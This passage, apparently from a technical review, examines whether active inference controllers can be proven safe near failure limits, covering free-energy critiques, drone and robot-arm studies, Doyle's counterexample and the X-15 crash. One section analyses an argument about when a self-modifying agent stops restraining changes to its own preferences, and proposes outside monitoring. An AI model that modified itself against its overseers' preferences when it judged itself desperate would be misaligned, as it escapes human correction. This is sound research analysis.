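The main objection to the boundedness argument is that it assumes a steady state, whereas an engineer needs to prove that one exists and determine how much of its probability lies beyond the failure boundary. De Vries lists the steady state among the theory's assumptions. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, states the central idea as a conditional: if a thing and its surroundings have an attracting steady state, then the thing can be interpreted as steering itself and its environment back towards preferred states.

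Restoring the motor limit in the example shows how much depends on this premise. With u = −3x cut off at ±1, the average flow points outwards beyond |x| = 1. The formula for p(x) grows without limit as |x| increases, so it does not define a probability distribution, and the system has no steady state. White noise will eventually push x beyond recovery. The average time to failure is about 1.2 years with σ = 0.2 and about two and a half minutes with σ = 0.4.

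In the slower case, an observer could record the system for months and find an apparently steady distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Surprise would behave like a Lyapunov function throughout the recorded range, and the data would not show that the motor becomes too weak at |x| = 1. If the disturbance is instead bounded by 0.2, the earlier proof shows that the system stays within |x| ≤ 0.8, and that proof does not use free energy.

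A defender can reply that living things are observed to persist. A biologist may reasonably start from that fact and ask what else must be true. A new machine has no record of persisting, and the purpose of proving its stability before use is to avoid having to collect such a record.

### Disputes over the derivation

Even where a steady state exists, the step from it to an agent that infers and acts is controversial. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine the original derivation and find two definitions of the Markov blanket in the literature. One requires that internal and external states not directly influence each other, and the other requires that they be statistically independent once the blanket states are known. The paper gives counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other.

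They also construct systems that satisfy both definitions but for which no free energy of the required form exists. The derivation had dropped solenoidal terms without justification. A later version excludes many of these terms by assumption. Combined with the first definition, this assumption means that sensory states no longer influence internal states directly and active states no longer influence external ones, so it is unclear in what sense they are sensory or active.

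Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, ask how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and weakly coupled. They find the required independence between internal and external states when they count only effects proportional to the coupling strength. When they also include effects proportional to its square, the independence generally disappears unless several terms happen to cancel. Eliminating the solenoidal terms also requires a symmetry between perception and action that they consider very unusual in living systems.

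They also object that the theory describes the average flow over all the histories that could have led to a given blanket state, but an actual agent has only one history. For example, a house may be warming at some of the moments when its thermometer reads 20 °C and cooling at others, so the average rate of change at that reading may be zero. But if the heating came on a minute ago, the house is probably warming. This matters for safety because, close to failure, an engineer needs to know about the actual path and may learn little about it from the average.

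In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Friston, Da Costa and Parr respond to Biehl and colleagues by discussing solenoidal coupling in systems whose parts have few connections, and the difference between exact and approximate inference. Da Costa now prefers to define the blanket over whole trajectories rather than over states at one moment. There are only partial proofs of the conjecture that, in sufficiently complex systems, a blanket over trajectories implies a blanket over states. Aguilera and colleagues note that in recent versions of the theory, inference holds only on average, which weakens the conclusion about any individual agent.

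Biehl and colleagues state that their criticisms do not affect agents built to minimise free energy. But the boundedness argument does not carry over to those agents. De Vries distinguishes a "high road" to active inference, which starts from the physics of systems that persist, from a "low road", which starts from the rules of probability. The claim that surprise falls along the average flow is part of the high road. Engineers build agents by the low road, choosing a generative model and a goal prior and then computing. This procedure does not ensure that the agent and the real world together have a steady state, or that any such state matches the goal prior.

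### The charge of tautology

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a more general criticism in *Why I'm Not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and argues that anything derived from it can be derived directly from its premises without mentioning it. Friston agrees that the principle cannot be falsified. He compares it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion for particular systems. Experiments can contradict those equations, and they can likewise contradict a particular active inference model.

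The comparison is a fair defence of the principle as a method, because the steady-state formula did turn a desired spread of 0.05 into the control law u = −9x. But such a derivation is only as good as the details that go into it, and this formula gives the same law however strong the motor is. With |u| ≤ 1, the motor saturates at |x| = 1/9, and the recoverable set is no larger than before.

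## How active inference agents behave close to failure

The boundedness argument concerns systems that already persist. Designed agents allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can put them near a failure boundary and count how often they cross it. The clearest test so far uses a simulated drone that must stay above a minimum height.

### Preferring a height and staying above a limit

In the simulation by van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, the drone's height x changes once per time step:

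x_(t+1) = x_t + a_t + w_t

Here a_t is the climb the agent chooses and w_t is the vertical wind. The wind varies around an average with variance 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. For five steps of each run, the average wind blows downwards. Heights of 1 or less count as unsafe. The agent observes its height exactly, knows the wind's average and variance, and plans one step ahead. Climbing carries almost no penalty.

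Van de Laar and colleagues compared two agents. One has a chance constraint, which requires the predicted probability of being unsafe at the next step to be at most 1 percent. The other has only a goal prior, a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.18478. They chose that variance so that 1 percent of the prior lies below the safety limit of 1, which makes the two specifications look equivalent. In 10,000 runs of each agent, the share of runs below the limit mostly stayed under 1 percent for the chance-constrained agent. For the goal-driven agent, the share systematically exceeded 1 percent, and its worst steps were also worse.

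The difference follows from where each agent aims. To have a 1 percent chance of falling below 1, the average of the forecast must be 2.33 standard deviations above it:

1 + 2.33·√0.2 ≈ 2.04

The goal-driven agent aims at a height of 2, the mean of its prior. Wind gives its actual height a variance of 0.2, rather than the prior's 0.185, so the agent falls below 1 with probability 1.27 percent. A narrower prior would not reduce this probability, because climbing takes almost no effort and the agent therefore aims at exactly 2 whatever the prior's variance.

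A designer could move the prior's mean to 2.04, but that value is correct for only one level of wind. If the variance doubles to 0.4, an agent that aims at 2.04 falls below the limit 5 percent of the time, while a chance-constrained agent that knows the new variance aims at 2.47. Van de Laar and colleagues explain that a chance constraint restricts the agent's posterior belief, which is what it expects after accounting for the wind and its own action. A goal prior is only one input to that belief, and the resulting belief can violate the prior.

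The agents also differ above the target. The chance-constrained agent does nothing above 2.04, but the goal-driven agent descends. If an updraught carries both drones to 3 and the average wind is then zero, the chance-constrained drone stays there and has about a four in a million chance of being unsafe at the next step. The goal-driven drone goes back to 2, where its risk is again 1.27 percent.

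The chance constraint corrects the forecast. Let S be the predicted probability of being safe and ε the permitted risk. If 1 − S exceeds ε, the method multiplies the safe part of the forecast by (1 − ε)/S and the unsafe part by ε/(1 − S). A drone at 1.5 that does not climb has a 13.2 percent chance of being below 1, so the method multiplies the unsafe part by 0.076 and the safe part by 1.14, which raises the average of the forecast. The agent chooses a climb to match the corrected forecast and repeats the calculation until its choice stops changing. To keep the calculation manageable, the method replaces each corrected forecast with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, so the constraint holds only within a small tolerance.

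Van de Laar and colleagues also added a prior that makes large control actions improbable. The agent then returned to a safe height more gradually, and the violation lasted longer. In this framework, a prior against large actions can weaken a limit, whereas a safety filter removes forbidden commands regardless of how much effort they would save.

### One percent at every step

A limit of 1 percent per step is much weaker than it sounds. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 100 steps is

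1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The goal-driven drone's steps are independent because it aims at 2 again each time, and its risk is 72 percent. The chance-constrained drone's risk reaches 63 percent only if it begins every step at its threshold. Updraughts sometimes carry the drone higher, which lowers the risk.

Keeping the total risk over 100 steps at 1 percent would require a risk of about 0.01 percent per step, which means aiming for a height of 2.66. No height would bring the risk to zero, because a normally distributed wind has no maximum. Forward invariance is therefore impossible in this model, and a designer can only choose how rare violations should be and over what period.

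The simulation also puts no limit on how fast a drone can climb, so one that drops below 1 can always climb back at the next step. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent keeps to a stated probability, but not whether it would turn back early enough if its motor were weak.

### When active inference becomes classical control

An agent that chooses a sensible target may still become unstable if its motor is slightly stronger than its model assumes. Control theory already provides an answer about stability margins for one class of active inference agents.

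Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control applies to linear systems with normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost such as (Qx² + Ru²)/2, where Q weights the deviation x and R weights the control effort u. The optimal controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, with a regulator, which applies linear feedback to that estimate.

Van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2020), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, show when an active inference agent arrives at the same controller. They turn a cost ℓ into a goal prior proportional to exp(−λℓ), where λ sets the strength of the preference. For linear systems with normal noise and a quadratic cost, the agent's actions match those of LQG control in either of two cases:

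- The model contains no randomness, and the agent treats its estimate of the state as certain.
- The strength λ approaches zero.

In their simulation of a system with two states, the two controllers were already hard to tell apart at λ = 0.01.

At larger λ, the active inference controller makes smaller corrections, and they describe it as more conservative. For a single state that the agent observes exactly, with x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, noise variance σ² and a one-step plan, their general solution reduces to u = −Kx with

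K = ABQ / (B²Q + R(1 + λQσ²))

The agent's belief about the future combines its model with the goal prior, so it predicts that favourable noise will bring the system part of the way back to the goal, and it applies less control. Noise therefore has the same effect as a larger penalty on control.

When a system is unstable on its own, weak control is risky because deviations can grow. For example, with A = 1.5, B = Q = R = 1 and no noise, K = 0.75 and each step reduces a deviation to 0.75 of its size. With σ² = 2 and λ = 1, K falls to 0.375 and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.125 per step. Planning further ahead does not fix this, because K stays below the 0.5 needed for stability. Weakening the preference by lowering λ to 0.01 strengthens the control, raising K to 0.74.

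Whether this problem occurs depends on how the designer sets up the agent. If the predictions for each policy come from the model alone, noise adds the same amount to every policy's risk and does not weaken the feedback. When the problem does occur, the designer might not be able to detect it from the free energy. In the simulation by van de Laar and colleagues, the agent with λ = 1 ended with a lower free energy than the one with λ = 0.1, although its accumulated control cost was higher.

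### Doyle's counterexample

Postlethwaite (2000), in the e-mail *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, gives the stability margins of a continuous-time linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) that measures every state exactly. The loop tolerates any increase in gain, a gain reduction of at least 50 percent, and a phase shift of at least 60°. Digital controllers approach these margins as their sampling rate rises. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reports that no margins are guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

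Doyle's proof is an example with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller measures x₁ with noise and minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Let s be the strength of the disturbance w relative to the measurement noise. The optimal regulator gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q) for both states, and the filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + s). If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

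m < 1 + 1/(fd)

Both gains exceed 4, so the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 6.25 percent stronger than expected, whatever q and s are. With q = s = 1, it becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6 percent too strong or 8 percent too weak. With q = s = 9,600, it becomes unstable if the actuator is just 0.01 percent too strong. Engineers had often tried to improve robustness by lowering the penalty on control effort or assuming more noise, but in this example both changes reduce it.

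An LQG controller can still have reasonable margins. The running example, dx/dt = x + u + w, does, though they shrink. Suppose the feedback u = −3x acts on an estimate from a Kalman filter whose gain is also 3. Ignoring the motor limit, the lower gain margin changes from 1/3 to 5/9, or −5.1 dB, and the phase margin falls from about 70° to 39°. The loop no longer meets the US Air Force's usual requirement of ±6 dB and ±45°.

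Doyle's result applies directly to active inference agents whose controller is the same as the LQG controller. It also rules out a guaranteed margin that holds for every λ, because controllers with small λ come arbitrarily close to the LQG solution. Doyle's example uses continuous time and an unlimited horizon, so an active inference agent needs a fast sampling rate and a long planning horizon to approach it. At larger λ the controller differs from LQG and its margins could be better or worse, but no general theorem guarantees a minimum. Designers therefore have to check each agent's margins separately, as they do for LQG controllers.

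*Confidence-Aware Decision-Making and Control for Tool Selection* by Anil Meera and Lanillos (2024) proposes a quantity, "control confidence", that could help with such a check. It is the curvature of free energy with respect to the control, and measures how sharply the agent prefers its chosen action. In simulations of 300 two-joint arms with random masses and lengths, arms with higher confidence had smaller errors on average in position and velocity tasks. Their performance also tended to change less when a constant unexpected torque acted on the joints.

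This is statistical evidence of robustness, not a margin. Control confidence depends only on the linearised model of the arm and the agent's priors, so it stays constant during operation. It is quick to calculate in advance, but the agent can't use it to detect that the arm is approaching a limit.

### Stability proofs for robot controllers

Most active inference controllers for robots are simpler than LQG controllers. In *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019) built one for a real seven-joint arm. The agent's model leaves out the arm's mechanics. As in Friston and Ao's version, it predicts the desired motion, in which each joint moves smoothly to its target.

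Pezzato and colleagues compared the active inference controller with a model reference adaptive controller, a conventional design that makes the arm follow a chosen pattern of motion and adjusts itself by a rule designed to guarantee stability. The active inference controller adapted better to changes that its model left out, but they call a formal proof of its stability an open question.

*Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) linked active inference controllers directly to PID control and tested them on a real seven-joint arm. By learning some of its own settings, the controller damped oscillations and coped with poor initial values. These results are useful, but the evidence is experimental.

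*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) later identified a weakness in the standard controller. When something blocks the arm, the controller's belief about a joint's position settles between the measurement and the target. In one simulated collision, the sensor read −0.355 radians and the target was −0.2. The agent's belief was −0.304, about a third of the way from the measurement to the target, although the arm was not moving.

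This bias grows with distance from the target, so it is largest where an accurate estimate matters most. In the running example, if the agent is equally confident in its sensor and its prior, and its velocity estimate is negligible, it believes x is half its true value. At x = 1.5, it believes x is 0.75. A safety filter that relied on this belief would classify the system as still inside the recoverable interval |x| ≤ 0.8, even though failure was less than a second away.

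Learning the sensor's accuracy can make the bias worse. Baioumy and colleagues show that the learned noise variance settles at (y − μ)², the squared gap between the measurement y and the belief μ. The agent therefore mistakes its own bias for sensor noise and trusts the sensor less. If the example system is held at x = 1.5, with a prior variance of 0.1 and an initial sensor variance of 1, repeatedly updating the belief and the sensor variance brings the variance to about 2.05 and the belief to 0.07. The agent then believes it has almost reached its target and the sensor is very noisy.

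The control has a related problem called integrator windup. The standard controller keeps adding to its command while a prediction error persists. When an obstacle blocks the arm, the command grows until the motor saturates, and the arm overshoots once the obstacle is gone. Baioumy and colleagues compared the standard controller with an unbiased version in 100 simulated reaching tasks, with and without temporary collisions.

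| | Standard controller | Unbiased controller |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot without collision | 0.12% | 8.44% |
| Overshoot after collision | 43.9% | 11.65% |
| Error in position estimate, with collision | 0.17 rad | 0.0005 rad |
| Settling time after collision | 5.0 s | 5.9 s |

The standard controller looks much better without collisions, so someone who tested only under ordinary conditions would choose it, even though it overshoots nearly four times as far as the other controller after a collision. On the real arm, the standard controller also overshot strongly after a person had held the arm away from its set position. Baioumy and colleagues warn that such overshoot could be dangerous or damage delicate goods such as fruit.

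In an unstable system, windup can cause failure from a safe starting point. The free-energy controller for the running example changes u at the rate −κ(dx/dt + 2x). Let κ = 10, and suppose an obstacle holds x at 0.5 for three seconds. The command falls by 30, although the motor cannot go below −1. After release, the motor stays at full reverse, and the state passes zero after 0.7 seconds and −1 after 1.4 seconds. Beyond −1 it cannot recover, even without a disturbance. Ordinary feedback, u = −3x, would have brought the state back to zero.

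The unbiased controller separates the target from the state estimate. Its model includes the action explicitly and puts the target in a distribution p(u|x), so the agent can estimate where it is without assuming that it will reach its goal. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues introduced the design in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021), where it made detecting broken sensors simpler. With the standard controller, a collision can raise the prediction errors enough to make a healthy sensor look faulty.

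Baioumy and colleagues also prove convergence for the unbiased controller in one dimension by setting the gradients of free energy to zero. At that point, the action equals a control law chosen by the designer, such as a PID law, and the state belief is a weighted average of measurement and prediction. The proof shows where the calculation settles, but does not establish that the arm is stable under the chosen law. If a designer chose u = −0.5x for the running example, the action would correctly converge to it, but the state would still diverge, following dx/dt = 0.5x.

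Stronger proofs exist for estimation alone. Anil Meera and Wisse (2021), in *Dynamic Expectation Maximization Algorithm for Estimation of Linear Systems with Colored Noise*, prove that the estimation steps of a free-energy method converge for any stable linear system, even if the noise at one moment depends on earlier noise. They present this as important for robot safety. But the theorem does not apply to the running example, which is unstable without control, or cover a loop in which actions depend on the estimates. Convergent estimates do not guarantee an adequate margin in such a loop. In Doyle's example, the Kalman filter converges when the model is exact, but the complete loop still has almost no margin. *Free Energy Principle for the Noise Smoothness Estimation of Linear Systems* (2022) extends the method to learn how smoothly the noise varies, but leaves the stability of the combined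 estimator to future research because the two sets of updates affect each other.

A designer can use conventional control theory to prove that the closed loop is stable. *The State Space Formulation of Active Inference* (Grimbergen, 2019), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, rewrites active inference for linear systems as a standard control loop. It also gives a method for designing a stabilising controller with a linear matrix inequality, a type of condition that computers can solve efficiently. Badly chosen learning rates make the same kind of loop unstable, so the designer still has to check the loop's equations even though the controller minimises free energy.

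### Whether an agent would hesitate to change itself

All these controllers keep the same model and preferences while they operate. An agent that can rewrite its own model might also change whatever made it safe. Trevor Buteau, an independent researcher, argues in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) that an active inference agent would have a built-in reason for restraint. He considers recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly modifies itself to become more capable, and derives a penalty that rises with the square of the size of each change.

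The agent's model has four parts: how states produce observations, how actions change states, which observations it prefers, and what it initially believes. Buteau measures the size of a change from a probability distribution p to another distribution q by

d = 2·arccos(Σ √(p_i·q_i))

If a sensor model's reliability drops from 90 to 80 percent, d is about 0.28. For small changes, d²/2 approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions; here the two values are 0.040 and 0.037.

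Buteau then identifies two costs. An exact simulation of the modified agent would need as much computation as running it, so the current agent has to rely on an approximate forecast. If the modification changes perception, the agent remains uncertain about what its successor would observe, and this uncertainty counts as ambiguity in the expected free energy G. Any modification can also change the successor's behaviour. The current agent predicts the results with its current model and judges them by its current preferences. If it already expects to do well, a different policy looks worse, and this counts as risk. For small changes, the total satisfies

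G(modify) − G(stay) ≥ C·d_A² + C_r·d²

where d_A is the change in perception, d is the whole change, and C and C_r are positive constants. Doubling a modification therefore quadruples the minimum cost. The cost of perceptual changes also accumulates, because the original agent evaluates the whole sequence. Ten equal steps in one direction have a minimum cost 38.5 times that of ten separate first steps.

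The argument requires four assumptions:

- The agent evaluates modifications with the same expected free energy that it uses for every other decision.
- It cannot afford to simulate its successor exactly.
- Different models lead to sufficiently different behaviour.
- The change affects something observable in states that the agent expects to visit.

The assumption about visited states is a serious limitation near a failure boundary, because a good agent seldom goes there. Suppose the agent expects to spend 0.1 percent of its time near failure, and a modification reduces sensor reliability from 90 to 80 percent only in those states. The penalty for the modification is about 0.00004, a thousandth of what it would be if reliability fell in every state. Buteau considers it correct for an agent to be indifferent to a change with no observable consequence under its policy. This is the wrong priority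 for safety engineering, because the agent's behaviour in those rare states determines whether it recovers.

The ambiguity penalty also depends on how uncertain the agent really is about its successor. An agent that writes a new sensor model may know exactly what it has written. Buteau argues that limited computation still leaves the agent with uncertainty that grows with the size of the change, but the proof takes this growth from the argument about computing effort rather than deriving it separately.

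Buteau's simulations do not show whether the cost of modifying itself would deter an agent, because no simulated agent had to choose between modifications. The models were small and random, with 28 to 1,738 parameters. The ambiguity measure grew as the perceptual distance d raised to a power of 2.01 to 2.08, close to the predicted square. But the simulated agent predicted its successor by assuming that nothing had changed, so the measure equalled the divergence between the old and new models, which is approximately d²/2 in any case. The risk cost grew roughly in proportion to the change, with an exponent of about 1.0 to 1.2. Buteau regards the square as a lower bound, not a prediction of the measured growth. Changes to preferences had the clearest risk cost, while the costs of changes to dynamics and initial beliefs were hard to distinguish from numerical noise.

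### The desperate agent

The risk part of the bound applies only to an agent that expects to do reasonably well. Buteau calls an agent desperate if its model predicts it will fail to satisfy its preferences. Such an agent may predict that a radical modification will improve its outcomes, and the risk term then favours the modification instead of discouraging it.

In the simulations, the best random modification reduced predicted risk by 0.21 to 0.38 for desperate agents and by 0.002 to 0.011 for the others. Buteau describes this as a 100- to 400-fold relaxation of the restraint, though the tabulated averages give a factor of roughly 30 to 130. Buteau adds that the restraint never disappears, because some predicted risk remained even after the best modification. But that remaining risk measures how far the modified agent would still be from its preferences, not a penalty for modifying itself.

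The ambiguity term still applies to changes in perception, whether or not the agent is desperate, though a large enough reduction in risk can outweigh it. It does not protect the agent's preferences, because changing them leaves the sensor model as it was. Alignment drift is the gradual loss of preferences that match those of the people the agent serves. Buteau's bound on this drift depends entirely on the risk term, so it lapses when that term does.

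An agent can avoid the ambiguity cost without being desperate. In another simulation, Buteau selected modifications that gave the agent more influence over future observations. The changes were concentrated in the agent's model of dynamics, and the ambiguity cost stayed below one ten-millionth. The risk cost still grew over the course of these modifications, though it too may be absent for a desperate agent.

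The risk term restrains an agent most reliably when the agent is doing well, and may stop restraining it once it expects to fail. Control engineers want the opposite, as with a barrier filter, which restricts the agent most at the edge of the recoverable set.

Buteau replies that an aligned agent should behave this way. Its preferences concern what happens to the people it serves, so if it foresees failure, they face the same crisis and would endorse taking greater risks. On this account, an agent poses a real danger only if it is both desperate and already misaligned, and the bound makes it hard for an agent to become misaligned beforehand.

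This argument has some merit. At x = 1.1 in the running example, no permitted command can prevent failure, so allowing only those commands no longer protects anything. An unusual action might be worth trying, and the people affected might well agree.

But the agent uses its own model to judge whether it is desperate, and that model can be wrong. Suppose the system is at x = 0.3 and a faulty sensor reads 1.1. The agent predicts failure in about two seconds, while the people around it see a machine that is working normally. The agent and the people don't share a crisis, yet the agent can be perfectly aligned. Buteau acknowledges that a desperate agent is partly one with a poor model, and sees the relaxation as permission to overhaul a model discredited by its own predictions. Near a failure boundary, the overhaul could begin before anyone has found the faulty sensor.

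Buteau also points out that desperation should be visible in advance, because the expected free energy of leaving the model unchanged would rise and the agent would plan less far ahead and explore less. An outside monitor could track these quantities and block self-modification until a person had checked the sensors. The monitor would then restrain the agent when the agent's own risk penalty no longer did.

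## Whether a learned model can be trusted near the boundary

An agent with perfect sensors can err as badly as one that misjudges its state because of a faulty sensor if its model of the dynamics is inaccurate, and so can any safety filter or verifier that uses the same model. Sceptics base their case on this risk because a learned model is most accurate where it has the most data, and a well-run machine spends almost no time near failure. Data are therefore scarcest near the boundary, where the proof matters most.

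### A certificate for the wrong system

In the running example, dx/dt = x + u + w, deviations grow at a rate of 1. Suppose the true rate is 1.25. Full reverse can then hold the system against the worst disturbance only where 1.25|x| ≤ 0.8, so the recoverable set shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.8 to |x| ≤ 0.64. The barrier function B = 0.64 − x² is still positive at x = 0.7, so a filter that uses it will let the agent go there. If the worst disturbance then persists, full reverse cannot stop the outward motion, and the system fails after 2.5 seconds. A verifier would miss the mistake because it would check the certificate against the same wrong equation.

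Normal operation provides little evidence of which growth rate is correct. With u = −3x, the state stays within about 0.11 of zero, where the two rates predict velocities that differ by less than 0.03, while the disturbance alone can contribute 0.2. If the disturbances are random and independent, averaging will eventually distinguish the two rates, but it takes 49 times as many measurements at x = 0.1 as at x = 0.7. If the agent knows only that |w| ≤ 0.2, the data may never distinguish them, because some disturbances can make the two systems move identically anywhere up to |x| = 1.6, far outside the recoverable set.

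The model is also assumed to be linear. If the true dynamics are dx/dt = x + 0.4x³ + u + w, the cubic term at x = 0.1 is 500 times smaller than the largest disturbance. At x = 0.7 it is large enough to put the state beyond recovery, and someone who did not think to look for a cubic term would not discover this from any amount of data from the middle of the safe set.

### The X-15

Engineers met this problem in the 1950s, when they began to build adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation. The best-known early one flew on the X-15 rocket plane. The force of the air on the plane's control surfaces was almost zero at the top of a flight and very large on re-entry, so no fixed gain suited the whole flight.

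NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that used a simple reference model to set how fast the aircraft should rotate in response to the stick. The controller multiplied the difference between this rate and the actual rate by a gain. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size, which in effect left no upper gain margin.

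The system flew 65 times, to a maximum altitude of 108 km. It made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. But the controller adjusted its gain based only on the size of an oscillation. Pilot commands and other stray inputs could also lower the gain, sometimes just when the aircraft needed it to be high. At other times the gain rose above the critical value, and mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation made the aircraft's motion diverge.

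On 15 November 1967, the only X-15 with this adaptive controller broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how the aircraft drifted off its heading after an electrical disturbance and entered a spin at Mach 5 on the way down. Adams recovered from the spin into an inverted dive, but the controller then began to oscillate and prevented him from recovering from the dive.

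Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the pilot's recovery from it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives a broader explanation, citing failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, as well as oversights in cockpit design that affected the pilot's decisions. The adaptive controller was therefore one cause among several, but it failed in conditions its designers had not anticipated, when the pilot had few other options.

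### Proofs that left out the fast dynamics

In the years after the crash, theorists looked for adaptive rules with proofs. One such rule for the example sets u = −kx and lets the gain k rise whenever x is not zero:

dk/dt = γx²

Here γ > 0 is a learning rate. Leave out the motor limit and the disturbance, and let a be the unknown growth rate. The function

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

then changes at the rate dV/dt = −x². So x tends to zero and k stays bounded, whatever a is. The controller needs no model of the growth rate at all. By about 1980 several groups had proved similar results for a large class of linear systems.

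In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the guarantees from these proofs could fail when the real system differed only slightly from the model. The designer's model was dy/dt = −y + 2u. The real system also had a well-damped lag that acted about fifteen times faster, a kind engineers routinely leave out. With the feedback u = −ky, the modelled system is stable for every positive k. The real one is stable only up to about k = 17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The task required a gain of only 1, but a command signal at that frequency, or a small persistent disturbance, made the adaptive rule raise the gain until the loop became unstable.

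The rule for the example has the same weakness. Under a steady push of 0.2, x settles near 0.2/(k − 1), which is never zero, so k keeps rising. Suppose the motor has two successive lags of 0.05 seconds each, which make the loop unstable above k = 36. With γ = 10 and a starting gain of 3, k reaches 36 after about ten hours. Until then the controller seems to be improving, because x keeps shrinking.

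Theorists responded with several repairs. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. In the example, the gain stops at 3 if it changes only when |x| > 0.1. Projection keeps the gain within a range the designer chooses in advance. Leakage lets the gain decay in quiet periods, but in an unstable system the gain may decay too far, and x then grows in a burst until the gain recovers. All three depend on prior knowledge. The dead zone must be wider than the error that feedback cannot remove, and the permitted range must include a gain that works and exclude gains that excite the fast dynamics.

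Dydek and colleagues used modern methods to redesign the X-15 controller. The redesign adds an adaptive term to a conventional controller, calculates how much of the tracking error comes from saturated actuators, and adapts only to the rest. In simulation it recovered from the failure that the original could not handle. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller, but that goes further than the evidence. The new design explicitly allows for the kind of failure they simulated, and a simple feedback loop stood in for the pilot, so misleading instruments could not affect the outcome.

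### How much data it takes to stabilise a system

An agent could avoid relying on a designer's model by collecting enough data to build its own. Theorists have proved lower bounds on how much data this requires, even for linear systems.

*Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) considers an agent that has one uninterrupted run and no controller known to work. The system is x_(t+1) = Ax_t + u_t, where x now has d components. The agent measures every component exactly and there is no disturbance, but the agent does not know the matrix A. If it did, it could choose u_t = −Ax_t and bring the state to zero in one step.

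Chen and Hazan fill the matrix A with random numbers. The agent learns what A does in one direction from each observation, but the next state nearly always has a component in a direction the agent has not yet seen. The agent cannot cancel A's effect on that component, and with high probability the component's squared length at least doubles at every step. After d/8 steps, where d is the dimension of the state, the state's squared length is at least 2^(d/8 − 1). With 400 dimensions, the state's length grows by a factor of more than 20 million in 50 steps. The agent needs few observations, but the system may cross any failure boundary while the agent collects them.

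The theorem holds for every algorithm, including randomised ones, but it describes a worst case. The random matrices typically multiply the length of a state by about 6 at each step, whereas a real machine measured often enough would show far less growth between measurements. The theorem also does not apply if the agent starts with a stabilising controller.

*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies how many samples an agent needs to find a stabilising controller for systems that do not grow exponentially without control. Learning can be hard when a system has fewer controls than states. An example is a chain in which the control moves the last state and each state passes a fraction μ of its motion to the one before it. The agent has to stabilise the first state, but does not know the sign of the link leading to it. If it gets the sign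 wrong, its feedback will push the state in the wrong direction. To learn the sign, it has to detect the effect of a signal that has shrunk at every link.

Let κ be the number of steps before the control can influence every state, σ² the average squared size of the control, and δ the permitted probability of ending up with an unstable loop. For μ < 1, the number of samples N must satisfy

N·σ² ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3δ))

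With μ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 4 samples for two states, 243 for five and about 250,000 for ten. The result depends heavily on μ. With μ = 0.9 and ten states, the formula requires less than one sample, so it places no useful limit on the sample size.

Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with κ, provided every link is stronger than some known minimum. Learning is therefore manageable when κ is small, as it is for a robot arm with a motor at every joint. Their hard cases relied on noise that reached only some of the states, which made the system difficult to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) gives hard cases in which noise excites every mode. These systems can be easy to identify, yet the number of samples needed to stabilise them still grows exponentially with the number of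 states. A model that is accurate by ordinary statistical standards may therefore be too inaccurate to produce a stable controller.

### Copying an expert

A model trained on demonstrations from an expert who keeps the system safe can still be dangerous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small copying errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that is stable both with the expert and without any control.

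The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations, each with state variables x₁ and x₂. The expert keeps x₁ at zero, so the demonstrations show only how the expert responds to x₂. In one version of the first system, x₁ alone would grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, but its coupling to x₂ keeps it stable. The expert cancels that coupling and controls x₁ directly. An imitator learns the cancellation from the data, but the data don't show the direct control.

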